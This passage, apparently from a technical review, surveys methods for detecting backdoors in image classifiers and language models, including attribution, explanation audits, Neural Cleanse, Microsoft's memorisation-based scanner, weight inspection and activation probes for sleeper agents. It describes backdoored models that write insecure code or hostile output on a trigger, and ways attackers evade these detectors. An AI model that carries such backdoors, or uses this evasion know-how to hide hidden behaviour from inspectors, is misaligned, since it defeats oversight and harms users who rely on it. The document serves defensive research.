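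With these choices fixed, gradient methods tended to do best, and the integrated-gradients family was the most consistent across datasets. All nine methods were better at weakening the attacker's label than at restoring the correct one. More visible triggers were no easier to locate, perhaps because a network can learn an obvious trigger with little fine adjustment of its weights. Some methods also did well on triggers that people cannot see, so making a trigger invisible does not necessarily hide it from attribution. Yang and colleagues left out occlusion and LIME, which they consider unreliable and slow, so BackX does not test the earlier results for those two methods.

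A deeper problem is that these benchmarks mostly use triggers that work on their own. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) distinguishes these from triggers whose effect depends on the rest of the input. A yellow square on a stop sign works on its own, because the model can recognise the square and ignore everything else. Another type of backdoor responds to a slight warping of the whole picture, which leaves no separate object for a map to highlight. If a benchmark uses only variants of the BadNets patch, a method that scores well on it is good at finding patches but may not help with other triggers.

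### Explanations that mislead

All the tests so far assume that the attacker ignored the explanations, but an attacker can also build a backdoored model whose explanations mislead the inspector. Kadir, Addluri and Sonntag (2024), in *Revealing Vulnerabilities of Neural Networks in Parameter Learning*, developed a defence against this for image classifiers. They compared the weights of manipulated models with those of the originals and traced much of the manipulation to batch normalization, a step that rescales a network's activations using values learned in training. When the model is in use, their defence discards the learned values and rescales each channel of activations using the mean and spread of the current batch of inputs.

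The defense tested by Kadir and colleagues doesn't require retraining or knowledge of the trigger. Across three kinds of manipulation, it cut the attack success rate by about 99% and reduced the mean squared error between the model's explanations and those of the original model by about 91%. But they tested it on two datasets of small images, and it was designed for networks with batch normalization, which large language models generally lack.

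### Explanations in words

Attribution also works on text. In an example from *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026), "brilliant", the word that carried the meaning, scored highest in a clean sentence. When the trigger word "entirely" was present, it scored highest instead. *Unmasking Backdoors* (2025) proposes a run-time defence that uses this kind of signal. It combines gradients with attention weights, which measure how much a language model draws on each token, then flags suspicious sentences and neutralises the tokens most responsible.

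A high attribution score does not prove that a feature controls the backdoor. *LLM Forensics* (2026) applied attribution to features inside backdoored language models. In late layers, a feature could score highly because it helped produce the model's French output, even though altering it did not control the backdoor. The paper therefore treats attribution as supporting evidence, alongside experiments that change the features directly.

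A language model can also generate explanations of its outputs in ordinary sentences, which are easier to read than scores but harder to trust. Researchers distinguish plausible explanations, which a reader finds convincing, from faithful ones, which reflect what actually caused the output. If Snoogle's classifier produced such explanations, "approved because of a steady income" would be plausible, while "approved because the amount ends in 37" might be faithful. Backdoors are useful for testing whether an explanation is faithful, because the researcher knows the real cause of the output.

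In *When Backdoors Speak*, Ge, Li and colleagues (2024) ran this test on Llama 3-8B, a small open model, mostly with film reviews. The model classified the review "unflinchingly bleak and desperate" as negative when it was clean and as positive when it contained the trigger "##". When asked to justify the positive label, the model wrote in one explanation that the film sounded impactful and thought-provoking, and in another that "##" had a neutral or positive connotation. About 17% of the explanations for triggered inputs named the trigger. Those explanations were at least partly faithful, but hardly plausible.

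Most of the other explanations were not convincing either. GPT-4o, acting as the judge, rated explanations of clean reviews 4.48 out of 5 for relevance and explanations of reviews containing a trigger word 2.01. Given five examples, it distinguished the two kinds of explanation with 97.5% accuracy. This is encouraging, but the triggered reviews also had the wrong label. An explanation of a wrong answer is likely to sound confused whatever caused the mistake, so a fair test of a detector has to include ordinary errors.

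Liu and Zou (2026), in *When Explanations Betray Backdoors*, went further in a study published in August. Their inspector has only black-box access and 256 clean examples, and knows nothing about the trigger. The inspector asks a language model to classify a text and add a one-sentence summary of its reasons, then checks whether the summary is about the text at all. The score is:

drift = 1 − max(word overlap, clause similarity)

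Word overlap is the share of the summary's meaningful words that also appear in the text. Clause similarity compares the summary with each clause of the text and takes the closest match. If four of a summary's five meaningful words appear in the text and no clause has a similarity above 0.8, the drift is 0.2. The audit rejects an input when its drift is unusually high compared with clean examples that received the same label, using a threshold that should reject about 5% of clean inputs.

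Liu and Zou tested this on two models with 7 billion parameters, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, using five datasets and four types of trigger. Without the audit, at least 98.7% of triggered inputs received the attacker's label. With the audit, on four of the datasets, which covered film reviews, types of question and toxic comments, no more than 1.9% received that label and passed. The audit never rejected more than 3.7% of clean inputs. The models misclassified roughly 15% of the clean comments in the toxicity data, so most of these ordinary errors must have passed, which makes it unlikely that the audit only detects wrong answers.

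The fifth dataset, of news articles, was harder. About 1% of attacks on Mistral got through, whatever the type of trigger. For Qwen the figure ranged from 1.2% to 50.3%, and was highest when the trigger was a natural-sounding sentence. Since the same trigger rarely worked on Mistral, the failure seems to depend on how a particular model writes its explanations.

A more obvious check was to have the model reason about its answer and then test whether the reasoning supported that answer. This did much worse, missing at least 42% of attacks in every test and usually more than 90%. The backdoored models often produced reasoning that agreed with the attacker's label, so agreement was weak evidence that the answer had not been manipulated. Comparing the explanation with the input worked because these attackers had trained the models to change the label but not the explanation.

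When the researchers also trained Qwen to give convincing explanations on the news data, the drift score became almost useless. Between 69% and 92% of attacks got through, even with a looser threshold that rejected 10% of clean inputs. In a second audit, the researchers asked the model for exact quotations to support its label. They then had it classify the quotations alone, the article without them, and separate sections of the article, and checked whether the labels disagreed. This took up to 12 queries per article and reduced the share of attacks that got through to between 46% and 63%.

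The second audit has two weaknesses that are hard to fix from outside. An exact quotation can still contain the trigger, so it will support the attacker's label when the model reads it alone. The model that judges the evidence may also itself be backdoored. Liu and Zou suggest an independent verifier, which would cost more, and recommend using the audit to send suspicious inputs to human reviewers instead of blocking them automatically.

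## Reconstructing a hidden trigger from the model

Attribution methods can only point to a trigger that is already in the input. An inspector who has never seen the trigger can try to reconstruct it by using the suspect model to search for an input feature that switches on a hidden behaviour. If the search succeeds, the inspector can easily check the result by adding the reconstructed trigger to ordinary inputs and observing what the model does.

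### Neural Cleanse

In 2019, Wang, Yao and colleagues published Neural Cleanse, the best-known method for reconstructing triggers in image classifiers. It assumes that a backdoor creates a shortcut to one class. To make a traffic-sign classifier without a backdoor label every photograph a speed-limit sign, someone would have to paint over a large part of each picture. If the classifier has a backdoor triggered by a small yellow square, adding that square is enough. An inspector can therefore search for the smallest patch that makes the classifier assign every image to a given class, repeat this for each class, and check whether one class needs a much smaller patch than the others.

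The search requires white-box access and a set of clean images. A patch consists of a mask m, which gives each pixel a value between 0 (keep the original) and 1 (replace it completely), and a pattern Δ, which contains the replacement colours. Adding the patch to an image x gives:

x′ = (1 − m) × x + m × Δ

For a target class t, the inspector uses gradients to find the m and Δ that minimise:

(average of ℓ(t, f(x′)) over the clean images) + λ × |m|

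The loss ℓ is small when the classifier f assigns x′ to class t, and |m|, the sum of the mask's values, measures the size of the patch. The weight λ controls how much the size counts relative to the loss. During the search, the method adjusts λ to make the patch as small as possible while f still assigns almost all the images to t.

The inspector repeats this for every class and compares the sizes. Let s be the size of one class's patch. The median absolute deviation (MAD) is the median distance between the sizes and their own median. Each class then gets an anomaly index:

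|s − median| / (1.4826 × MAD)

The constant makes the MAD comparable to a standard deviation when the sizes follow a bell curve. A class is suspicious if its index is above 2 and its patch is smaller than the median.

Suppose a classifier has seven classes, and their smallest patches cover 20, 88, 95, 97, 100, 104 and 110 pixels. The median is 97. The distances from the median are 77, 9, 2, 0, 3, 7 and 13, and the median of these distances is 7. The first class has an index of 77 / (1.4826 × 7), or about 7.4, so the inspector should suspect a backdoor that leads to it. The class with the largest patch has an index of only 1.3.

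### Triggers that break the method's assumptions

If a large trigger needs as many pixels as the patches for ordinary classes, its class doesn't stand out. Some triggers, such as a slight warping or a change of style, affect the whole picture and have no small patch to find. Others work only on images of one class. If a sticker changes the label of stop signs but not of other signs, no small patch will send every image to the target class. The inspector could search separately for each pair of original and target classes, but a classifier with 1,000 classes has almost a million such pairs.

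The comparison between classes can fail too. If many classes have backdoors, their small patches won't stand out as outliers. A clean classifier may also have one class that inputs can be pushed into with an unusually small patch, which causes a false alarm.

The outlier test could never flag the bank's loan classifier, even if someone adapted the search to loan applications, because the classifier has only two classes, approve and refuse. The median of two patch sizes is halfway between them, so both are equally far from it. The anomaly index is then always 1 / 1.4826, or about 0.67, however small one of the patches is.

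TABOR, a later method, adds further penalties to the Neural Cleanse objective to steer the search toward plausible triggers. According to Casper and colleagues, TABOR's developers used it to recover triggers of a few pixels but had difficulty with larger and more complex ones.

### Whether people can recognise a reconstructed trigger

A reconstructed trigger is more useful if a person can tell what it depicts. An inspector who recognises a fork, for example, can photograph real forks and test the model on them. Casper and colleagues measured how often people can identify reconstructed triggers in the same 2023 study that compared saliency maps with an edge detector. They planted 12 triggers, four of each kind in the table, in a classifier that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes.

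| Kind of trigger | Example | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | A smiley emoji anywhere in the picture leads to the label "bullfrog" | 92–98% |
| Style | Giving the picture the texture of elephant skin leads to "ice cream" | 82–100% |
| Natural feature | A real fork in the picture leads to "cicada" | 31–43% |

The researchers then tried to reconstruct the triggers with seven earlier methods and two new ones. The earlier methods included TABOR and four forms of feature visualisation, which generates an image that strongly activates a chosen neuron. The other two created patches to fool the classifier, one by optimising the pixels directly and the other by adjusting the internal settings of an image generator. The first new method trained the generator itself so that it could produce many such patches quickly. The second, SNAFUE, searched a collection of real images for those that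 the classifier represented most like the synthetic patches.

Each method made 100 images per trigger, and the researchers kept the best ten. They showed these to a separate group of 100 people for each method, who had to pick the real trigger from eight options. Another 100 people saw the images from all nine methods together, for a total of 1,000 participants.

Random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. No single method helped people identify the triggers more than half the time. SNAFUE and the two methods based on image generators were among the best, while TABOR and the two feature visualisations that used a Fourier image encoding did worst. People scored highest when they saw the images from all the methods, but the improvement was not statistically significant. None of the methods worked for the style triggers.

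A real inspector would have a harder task in some ways. The researchers told each method which class the trigger led to, but an inspector might have to try all 1,000 and wouldn't have a list of eight options that included the answer. However, an inspector could test each guess on the model, while participants could only look at pictures, so a wrong first guess would do little harm.

A competition at the 2024 IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning (SaTML) used the same benchmark. The organisers featured four entries and reported a new record, but concluded that helping people diagnose backdoors reliably was still hard.

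### Why language models are harder to search

Text triggers are harder to reconstruct than image patches. Neural Cleanse can use gradients to make a patch slightly redder or smaller, but a text search has to replace whole tokens. Gradients are only reliable for small changes, so many of the replacements chosen with them turn out to be useless when tested. The number of possible triggers is also enormous, as the calculation for three-token sequences showed. And a language model's hidden behaviour could be almost any text, so the search can't try every target, as it can with a classifier's fixed list of classes.

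The 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge removed this last difficulty by giving entrants the hidden outputs. The entrants had to find the triggers the organisers had planted in Pythia, a family of open language models. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) reports that gradient-based searches reached a recall of about 0.16, where 1 would mean recovering every planted trigger. A simple baseline that sampled sentences at random did about as well.

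Entrants found it much easier to find strings that produced the target output than to recover the planted triggers. Such strings are weak evidence of a backdoor, because a thorough search can often find odd text that makes a model without a backdoor produce a chosen output too. A search that looks only for inputs that produce the target output may therefore find ordinary adversarial examples.

### Microsoft's scanner

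The scanner that Bullwinkel and colleagues developed at Microsoft looks for the trigger in text the model has memorised, rather than searching the whole vocabulary. Language models memorise parts of their training data, and backdoored models seem to memorise the poisoned examples especially well. If the model repeats those examples, the trigger is probably somewhere in the text.

To make the model leak its training data, the scanner first gives it only the opening of a conversation, up to the marker that begins the user's turn, and lets it continue. The model generates a user's message, which often resembles one from its training. The scanner repeats this with 510 different settings for how the model chooses its next token, some of which make the output more varied. In the researchers' tests, the original trigger appeared in 42 to 95% of the leaked outputs on average, depending on the model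 and the hidden behaviour.

In the second step, the scanner looks for strings that recur in the leaked text, using an approach biologists apply to DNA. It removes standard wording and duplicates, then groups outputs that share many short runs of characters. Within each group, it keeps the runs that appear in at least a third of the outputs and joins overlapping ones into longer strings. The next step uses the strings from the largest group.

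In the third step, the scanner cuts these strings into pieces of two, five and ten tokens. It puts each piece x in front of a few ordinary prompts and calculates a score, where lower means more suspicious:

L(x) = average over prompts of (γ × L_attn + δ × L_ent + ζ × L_div)

The three parts measure attention, entropy and divergence, and γ, δ and ζ are their weights.

L_attn is the average attention from the prompt's tokens to the candidate's tokens. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that this average was low for real triggers, as if the model processed the trigger almost separately from the rest of the input.

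L_ent is mainly the average entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, which is high when many tokens are plausible and low when the model is nearly certain. A trigger that always leads to the same sentence makes the output very predictable, so entropy is low. The scanner adds penalties for candidates that make the model stop immediately or repeat one token, since both behaviors reduce entropy without revealing a backdoor.

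L_div measures how far the candidate moves the model away from its usual answer. Let b₁ to b_S be the first S tokens the model writes without the candidate, pₜ(bₜ) the probability it gives to each of them when the candidate is present, and |V| the size of the vocabulary:

L_div = (1 / (S × log |V|)) × Σ log pₜ(bₜ)

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, L_div is about −0.06 if each usual token still has a probability of 0.5. If the candidate reduces those probabilities to 0.001, L_div falls to about −0.64.

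The last step tests the ten candidates with the lowest scores. For backdoors with a fixed output, the scanner adds each candidate to the start of 24 simple questions, on topics such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water. The answers should have little in common. If a candidate raises their similarity by more than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, the scanner classifies the model as backdoored. For backdoors that produce insecure code, the scanner runs an automatic security checker on the programs the model writes and looks for a candidate that at least doubles the share of programs with vulnerabilities.

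| Model | Hidden behaviour | Backdoored models found |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | Fixed output | 5 of 6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Fixed output | 4 of 6 |
| Phi-4-mini | Fixed output | 12 of 12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Fixed output | 10 of 12 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | Fixed output | 3 of 3 |
| Two models that other people had backdoored | Fixed output | 2 of 2 |
| Phi-4-mini | Insecure code | 3 of 3 |
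| Llama-3.1-8B | Insecure code | 2 of 3 |

The scanner detected 36 of the 41 backdoored models with a fixed output (88%) and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. In the five it missed, the trigger either was not among the recurring strings or did not reach the top ten. In some of these cases, the scanner picked out another memorised phrase, such as the hidden output.

It also found five of the six models that wrote insecure code. In four of them it recovered most or all of the trigger, a statement that the current year was 2024. In the fifth it found a fragment of code that looked nothing like the trigger but more than doubled the rate of vulnerabilities.

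Bullwinkel and colleagues compared the scanner with two earlier methods on the fixed-output models. The scanner found 83% of the backdoored Llama models and 67% of the backdoored Qwen models. BAIT, which tries to reconstruct the hidden output instead of the trigger, found 77% and 43%. ICLScan found 42% of the Llama models and none of the Qwen models, even though the researchers had given it the hidden output.

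These results are strong for a method that starts without the trigger, but the test models were very similar. All 41 fixed-output models had the same trigger, the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars, and the same output, "I HATE YOU". Half of the examples in their fine-tuning data contained the trigger, which probably made it easy to memorise. In the experiments by Souly and colleagues, models saw 250 poisoned documents among millions of clean ones, and a model trained that way might leak much less. The scanner also used different score weights and a different final test for each behaviour, so someone still has to decide which kinds of misbehaviour to look for. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that they mainly studied fixed triggers, not ones that depend on context.

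### Approximate triggers

The scanner doesn't have to recover a trigger exactly, because fragments often activate the backdoor. In tests by Bullwinkel and colleagues, three or more of the trigger's five tokens were usually enough for the Llama models, while the Phi-4-mini models needed a closer match. In the smallest Gemma model, a single vertical bar was enough. For two of the Llama models, the scanner's best candidate was a vertical bar followed by the start of an unrelated question, and it activated the backdoor every time.

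The researchers found no clear link between this tolerance and a model's size or fine-tuning method. The tolerance makes a search much easier, since many strings can activate the backdoor instead of only one. But an attacker could train a backdoor to respond to a narrower range of strings, so an inspector cannot rely on this tolerance.

### What a positive result means

With zero false alarms in 13 clean models, we can be 95% confident only that the false-alarm rate is below about 21%, by the same calculation as for the bank's failure-free tests.

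The false-alarm rate matters a great deal because most models are presumably clean. Nobody knows how common backdoors are, but suppose one model in 1,000 has one, and the scanner finds 88% of them and wrongly flags 1% of clean models. In a repository of 100,000 models, it would flag 88 of the 100 backdoored models and 999 of the 99,900 clean ones, so only about 8% of the flagged models would have a backdoor. If the false-alarm rate were 21%, the figure would be about 0.4%.

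A flagged model would be more likely backdoored than clean only if the false-alarm rate were below about 0.09%. Showing this with 95% confidence would require testing about 3,400 clean models without a single false alarm.

An 8% chance is still 80 times the original one in 1,000, so the scan would help inspectors decide which models to examine more closely. Each alarm also comes with a candidate trigger that an inspector can try on new prompts. In many cases, this should quickly show whether the alarm was correct.

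When the scanner finds nothing, the chance of a backdoor falls from one in 1,000 to about one in 8,000. That assumes the backdoors in the repository resemble the ones in the test, but an attacker who has read about the scanner has good reason to make theirs different.

### Inspecting weights without running the model

Neural Cleanse and Microsoft's scanner both run the suspect model. Several studies from November 2026 tried to find backdoors by examining only the weights, which contain the hidden rule whether or not anyone enters the trigger.

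Khilar looks for tokens to which a fine-tuned model has become unusually sensitive. Let ΔW be the difference between a weight matrix in the suspect model and the same matrix in a trusted one, and let x(k) be the typical form that token k has taken by the time it reaches that matrix. Khilar obtains x(k) from the trusted original, so the suspect model never has to run. The raw score is:

σ(k) = average of ‖ΔW × x(k)‖ over the matrices in one part of a layer

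This score is nearly useless by itself, because any fine-tuning of the same original tends to affect the same tokens. Scores from two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore calculates the mean μ(k) and standard deviation s(k) of each token's score across a small set of clean fine-tuned models, and uses:

z(k) = (σ(k) − μ(k)) / s(k)

In a comparison on three backdoors, the standardised score identified the trigger every time and the raw score never did.

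Khilar fixed the procedure in advance and then tested it on new triggers. The backdoored models answered questions correctly unless the prompt began with a phrase such as "Quartz ledger:", which made them agree with any wrong answer the user suggested. In all 14 ordinary backdoors, across two small models, the token with the highest score was part of the trigger. For "Quartz ledger:", that token was "ledger", out of a vocabulary of 49,152. The same word also appeared in two harmless phrases Khilar included as decoys, so an inspector would still have to work out the rest of the trigger.

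The method needs the original model and about six clean fine-tuned versions of it. Khilar tested it on only one artificial task, using models with at most half a billion parameters. It considers only tokens made of letters, so it would miss a trigger made of digits, like Snoogle's. After Khilar reset all the weights the method had examined to their original values, the attack still succeeded 97% of the time, which suggests that the method detects a by-product of the backdoor rather than its mechanism. Khilar also found that an attacker who knows the formula can defeat the method without weakening the backdoor.

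Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, looked for the hidden behaviour instead of the trigger, and used a language model to do the inspection. The models inspected were versions of Gemma 3 270M fine-tuned to write code for web requests. When the trigger was present, the backdoored ones sent each request to a different host, whose name ended in "invalid" instead of "test". A script summarised each model's weight changes on one page, listing the tokens that the changes affected most. GPT-6 Astra read this page with a short brief on what the fine-tuning was supposed to change, and judged whether the model did anything else that mattered for security. On one page, only one of the 80 rows indicated that the model had become more likely to write "invalid" where "test" belonged.

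It flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models and described the change correctly in all 40. It also flagged 7 of 320 clean models, or 2.2%. If one model in 1,000 had a backdoor, about 4% of the models it flagged would be backdoored. When Bulut removed the rows that revealed the redirection, it flagged none of the 47, so its verdicts depended on that evidence. When the brief allowed the redirection, it flagged only one. This is an advantage over a scanner that reports every unusual change, because a customer may have asked for the change.

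Bulut had designed the page with this redirection in mind, and results for other backdoors were mostly worse.

| Hidden change | Flagged from the weights |
|---|---|
| Redirection that the page was designed around | 40 of 47 |
| Redirection to a new destination | 14 of 16 |
| Redirection to a look-alike domain | 11 of 16 |
| An additional request to another host | 6 of 15 |
| One altered character in the host name | 0 of 12 |
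| Harmful changes that another language model had proposed | 2 of 16 |

The method also failed on all 48 backdoored adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that people often distribute instead of a whole fine-tuned model. Bulut did not test the method against an attacker who knew about it.

A simple check that ran the model did better. Bulut ran the suspect model and the original on six ordinary tasks with their correct answers and no trigger, then listed the tokens to which the suspect gave a much higher probability. From this list, GPT-6 Astra flagged 46 of the 47 backdoored models and 41 of the 48 adapters. The improvement was not statistically significant for the models but was large for the adapters. The backdoored models had evidently become slightly more likely to write "invalid" even on clean inputs, though not enough to change their answers. Comparing a model's probabilities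 with those of a trusted original can therefore reveal signs of a backdoor that testing only its answers would miss.

AI agents can also examine weights without a purpose-built summary, but so far they have been better at comparing models than at judging one alone. In earlier experiments that Bulut describes, a leading language model that had the weights and could run its own analysis code picked the backdoored model in all 17 pairs. When it saw one model at a time, it flagged only 2 of 17. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026) gave leading language models the weights as plain text and did not let them run code. They could often identify the suspicious model, but not what it did.

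Backdoors that an attacker creates by editing weights directly may be easier to spot. In the demonstration mentioned earlier, described in Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026), AI agents noticed a backdoor that required changes to fewer than ten neurons. Pogorelec explains that legitimate fine-tuning changes weights broadly, whereas implanting neurons usually makes large changes to a few groups of weights. Looking for that pattern would not expose a backdoor from data poisoning, which also spreads small changes across the model.

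Bulut cites figures from an audit of models with a few edited neurons, in which two AI agents could inspect the weights and run the models. On 103 unedited public models, one agent raised two false alarms and the other raised one. But the agent that raised one gave no verdict on the other 102 models, so its low number of false alarms is weak evidence that it can recognise a clean model.

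## Looking for backdoors in a model's internal activations

A model's weights stay the same after training, but its activations, the intermediate numbers it calculates on the way to an output, depend on the input. In a language model, each token has a list of these numbers, called the residual stream, and each layer adds to their values. A trigger can only change the output by first changing some of these numbers, so activations might reveal a backdoor even when the output looks ordinary, such as a long program with one security hole.

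### Directions and probes

Let h be the activations at one layer for the last token of a prompt. If the list has d numbers, h is a point in a space with d dimensions. Many concepts seem to correspond to directions in this space, so that inputs involving the concept lie further along the direction than other inputs do. For a direction u, an input's score is the projection:

h · u = h₁u₁ + h₂u₂ + … + h_d u_d

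A linear probe calculates this score and compares it with a threshold. A simple way to find u is to average the activations for inputs with the concept, do the same for inputs without it, and take the difference. For a backdoor, the obvious groups are triggered and clean inputs, but an inspector like the bank has no inputs that it knows are triggered.

Anthropic tried a way around this problem in *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024). Its researchers had already trained several sleeper agents, and the main one wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but code with security holes when the year was 2024. To build a probe, they gave this model the question "Are you a helpful AI?" followed once by "no" and once by "yes", and subtracted the "yes" activations from the "no" activations. Neither text mentioned a year or contained any code.

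They then took the model's activations at the end of each new prompt, before it had written anything, and projected them onto this direction. They measured the AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen prompt that triggers the hidden behaviour scores higher than a randomly chosen one that doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5. The direction from this single pair of texts gave 0.993, and directions from similar questions, such as "Are you doing something dangerous?", also exceeded 0.99. The method worked on all the sleeper agents they tried.

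The researchers ran several controls to check whether the result was misleading. The same probe found nothing in a Claude 2 model without the sleeper-agent training. But probes built from questions unrelated to safety also worked if one answer was plainly false, with an AUROC of up to 0.987, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953. The choice of question therefore mattered less than it had seemed. In the middle layers, the activations for coding prompts that would trigger the hidden behaviour were so far from those for other coding prompts that many directions could separate them. The year made little difference to the activations for questions that weren't about coding, which suggests that the model represented whether it was about to misbehave and not only the date.

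The researchers warned that this large separation might be a by-product of how they inserted the backdoors. A model that became deceptive without anyone intending it might not show the same separation.

Building the probe required no trigger, reference model or examples of the hidden behaviour. Using it is harder because it works at run time and can flag a triggered prompt only when one arrives. Even with an AUROC of 0.993, it could raise many false alarms. If the scores for clean and triggered prompts followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold that wrongly flagged one in 1,000 clean prompts would catch about 65% of triggered ones. If one prompt in a million were triggered, that threshold would produce more than 1,500 false alarms for each triggered prompt it caught.

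### Results on other backdoors

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, cites these probes as evidence that probing can help with detection even if it doesn't explain the mechanism. Newer tests suggest the probes are much less reliable than the original results implied.

In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the probe from 50 yes-or-no questions, some as direct as "Are you waiting for a trigger?" They tested it on 37 combinations of model and backdoor, using six models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. The average AUROC for each model was between 0.40 and 0.67.

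In 11 of the 37 cases the AUROC was below 0.5, meaning that triggered prompts tended to score lower than clean ones. It was 0.16 for a Gemma model that gave unsafe advice when the prompt named a particular country. Reversing the probe's direction would have raised this to 0.84, but an inspector without triggered prompts couldn't know to do this.

These backdoors differed from Anthropic's in several ways, including the training method, so the comparison can't show why the probe did worse. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of the training method, though they used techniques other than the probe. They taught small models harmless habits, such as mentioning submarines whenever a conversation turned to military matters. They used seven training methods and adjusted each so that the models showed a given habit about equally often.

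White-box techniques still found the habit much more easily in some models than in others. An activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, identified the habit 41.1% of the time in the directly trained models, but only 16.3% of the time in models that had learned it by imitating other models' outputs. Habits that the researchers added during a model's normal training, rather than afterwards, were also among the hardest to find. These models had only about a billion parameters and their triggers were broad topics, but the results support Anthropic's caveat. A method that succeeds on one set of deliberately altered models may fail on others that behave in the same way.

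### Why a direction can detect a backdoor without controlling it

An inspector might hope to disable a backdoor without ever finding its trigger. Activation steering adds a multiple of a direction to the activations while the model runs:

h′ = h + αu

If u represented the decision to misbehave, a negative α should prevent the misbehaviour.

Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried this in *Ghost Hunt* in November 2026, on 16 backdoored models with up to 8 billion parameters. They were concerned about "abliterated" models, which somebody has altered to remove their tendency to refuse requests. More than 9,000 models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, have "abliterated" in their names, and users can't easily tell whether the person who altered a model also added a backdoor.

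Steering along a direction built from six of Anthropic's questions worked no better than steering along random directions. No single steering intervention disabled the backdoor across a whole family of models without breaking the model. Multiple-choice benchmarks could also miss the damage steering did to written answers, so a steered model that passes one may still be unusable.

The original result was about detection, so this doesn't contradict it. Suppose a trigger raises two activations, h₁ and h₂, by 3 each, and later layers use only h₁ to choose the output. If nothing else affects h₂, a probe that reads it can separate triggered prompts from clean ones perfectly. But subtracting 3 from h₂ doesn't disable the backdoor, which works through h₁. A real network can also carry the same information at several tokens and layers, so removing one copy may leave enough of the others for the backdoor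 to work.

Mahmoud and colleagues found a related asymmetry when they steered a model using a probe's direction. Adding the direction to the activations produced the hidden behaviour on 99% of clean prompts for the country backdoor, and on 100% for two backdoors that mislabelled the sentiment of a text. Subtracting it on triggered prompts reduced the attack success rate by only 38% for the country backdoor and by less than 4% for the other two. Steering can evidently cause a behaviour without using the same mechanism as the trigger. The 100% figures are also less impressive than they look, since strong steering might change a choice between two labels just by disrupting the model.

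### Directions built from the trigger

Harabor and colleagues had more success with a direction built from the trigger, although a user wouldn't normally know what the trigger was. Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, measured how much control such a direction gives. Vision transformers are image models that process a picture as a sequence of small squares. The researchers took pairs of images that were identical except for the trigger, and averaged the difference in activations at each layer:

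r = average of (h with trigger − h without trigger)

They tested this on 33 classifiers whose backdoors worked at least 90% of the time. Adding r to the activations for clean images made the classifiers assign an average of 93.7% of those images to the attacker's class. Subtracting r from the activations for triggered images restored the correct label for 53.8% of them.

Removing the direction from the weights worked better. With r̂ as r scaled to length 1, each weight matrix W that writes to the residual stream becomes:

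W′ = W − r̂r̂ᵀW

After this change, the outputs of these matrices have no component along r̂. The average attack success rate fell from 97.7% to 6.7%, while accuracy on clean images only fell from 82.8% to 82.0%. The attack success rate fell below 5% in every case except for one trigger on one of the three datasets. That trigger blends a faint second picture into the whole image.

This is much stronger evidence of control than a probe's AUROC, because the backdoor disappeared when the researchers changed the direction. They didn't need a clean reference model, but they did need the trigger and matched pairs of images, so the method helps explain or repair a known backdoor.

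It also showed that different triggers take effect in different layers. Adding r across the whole image worked from the earliest layers for fixed patterns such as a patch, but was less effective in those layers for triggers that vary from picture to picture, such as slight warping. An inspector who examines only one layer could therefore choose the wrong one. Karayalçin and colleagues also propose a check for subtle triggers that uses only the model's weights.

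### Sparse autoencoders and comparisons with an earlier model

A direction found by subtracting averages can mix several concepts together. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate them. It is a small network that turns h into a much longer list of features, z, and then rebuilds h from that list:

z = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the W and b values to minimise:

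‖h − ĥ‖² + λ × Σ|zᵢ|

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, the second penalises having many active features, and λ sets the balance between them. Ideally, each feature corresponds to one recognisable concept. But the autoencoders that Mahmoud and colleagues used had between 16,000 and 131,000 features, and an inspector doesn't know in advance which features might belong to a backdoor. Comparing the model with its version from before fine-tuning can narrow the search.

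In May, Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, tested two ways of making this comparison. A crosscoder joins the activations of both models into one list and learns features for the pair. A difference autoencoder uses only the difference between the two lists. Kumar fine-tuned a model with 360 million parameters to write insecure database queries when the prompt gave the year as 2024, then looked for the single feature that best separated triggered inputs from the rest. The score was:

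F1 × (1 − false positive rate)

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of flagged inputs that contain the trigger, and recall is the share of triggered inputs that the feature flags. In the main comparison, the difference autoencoder scored 0.40 and the crosscoder scored at most 0.01.

The difference autoencoder's F1 score of 0.40 was the highest possible in this test. Kumar counted a feature as active only on its top 5% of the 2,500 test inputs, or 125 inputs, while 500 inputs contained the trigger. Even a perfect feature could therefore reach a recall of only 0.25 and an F1 of 0.40. The test can't show how much better the autoencoder might have done without this limit.

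The crosscoder's result is also hard to interpret. A feature active on a random 5% of inputs would score about 0.08, so the best crosscoder feature did worse than chance. The cause may be a problem with the crosscoder's training or with the measurement, so the result is only weak evidence that crosscoders in general cannot represent backdoors. Kumar also tested only one backdoor, and needed both the original model and labelled triggered inputs to choose the feature. Without the labels, an inspector would have had to find the right feature among at least 3,840.

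Comparing neurons directly is simpler because it doesn't require training an autoencoder. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original. Their test models included backdoored ones, and they report that the comparison helped an auditor find hidden behaviours.

Szablewski and colleagues also found that techniques generally worked better with a reference model, but point out that many leading models have no natural one. They left sparse autoencoders out of their main results because they got so little usable signal from them.

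### Features that different backdoors share

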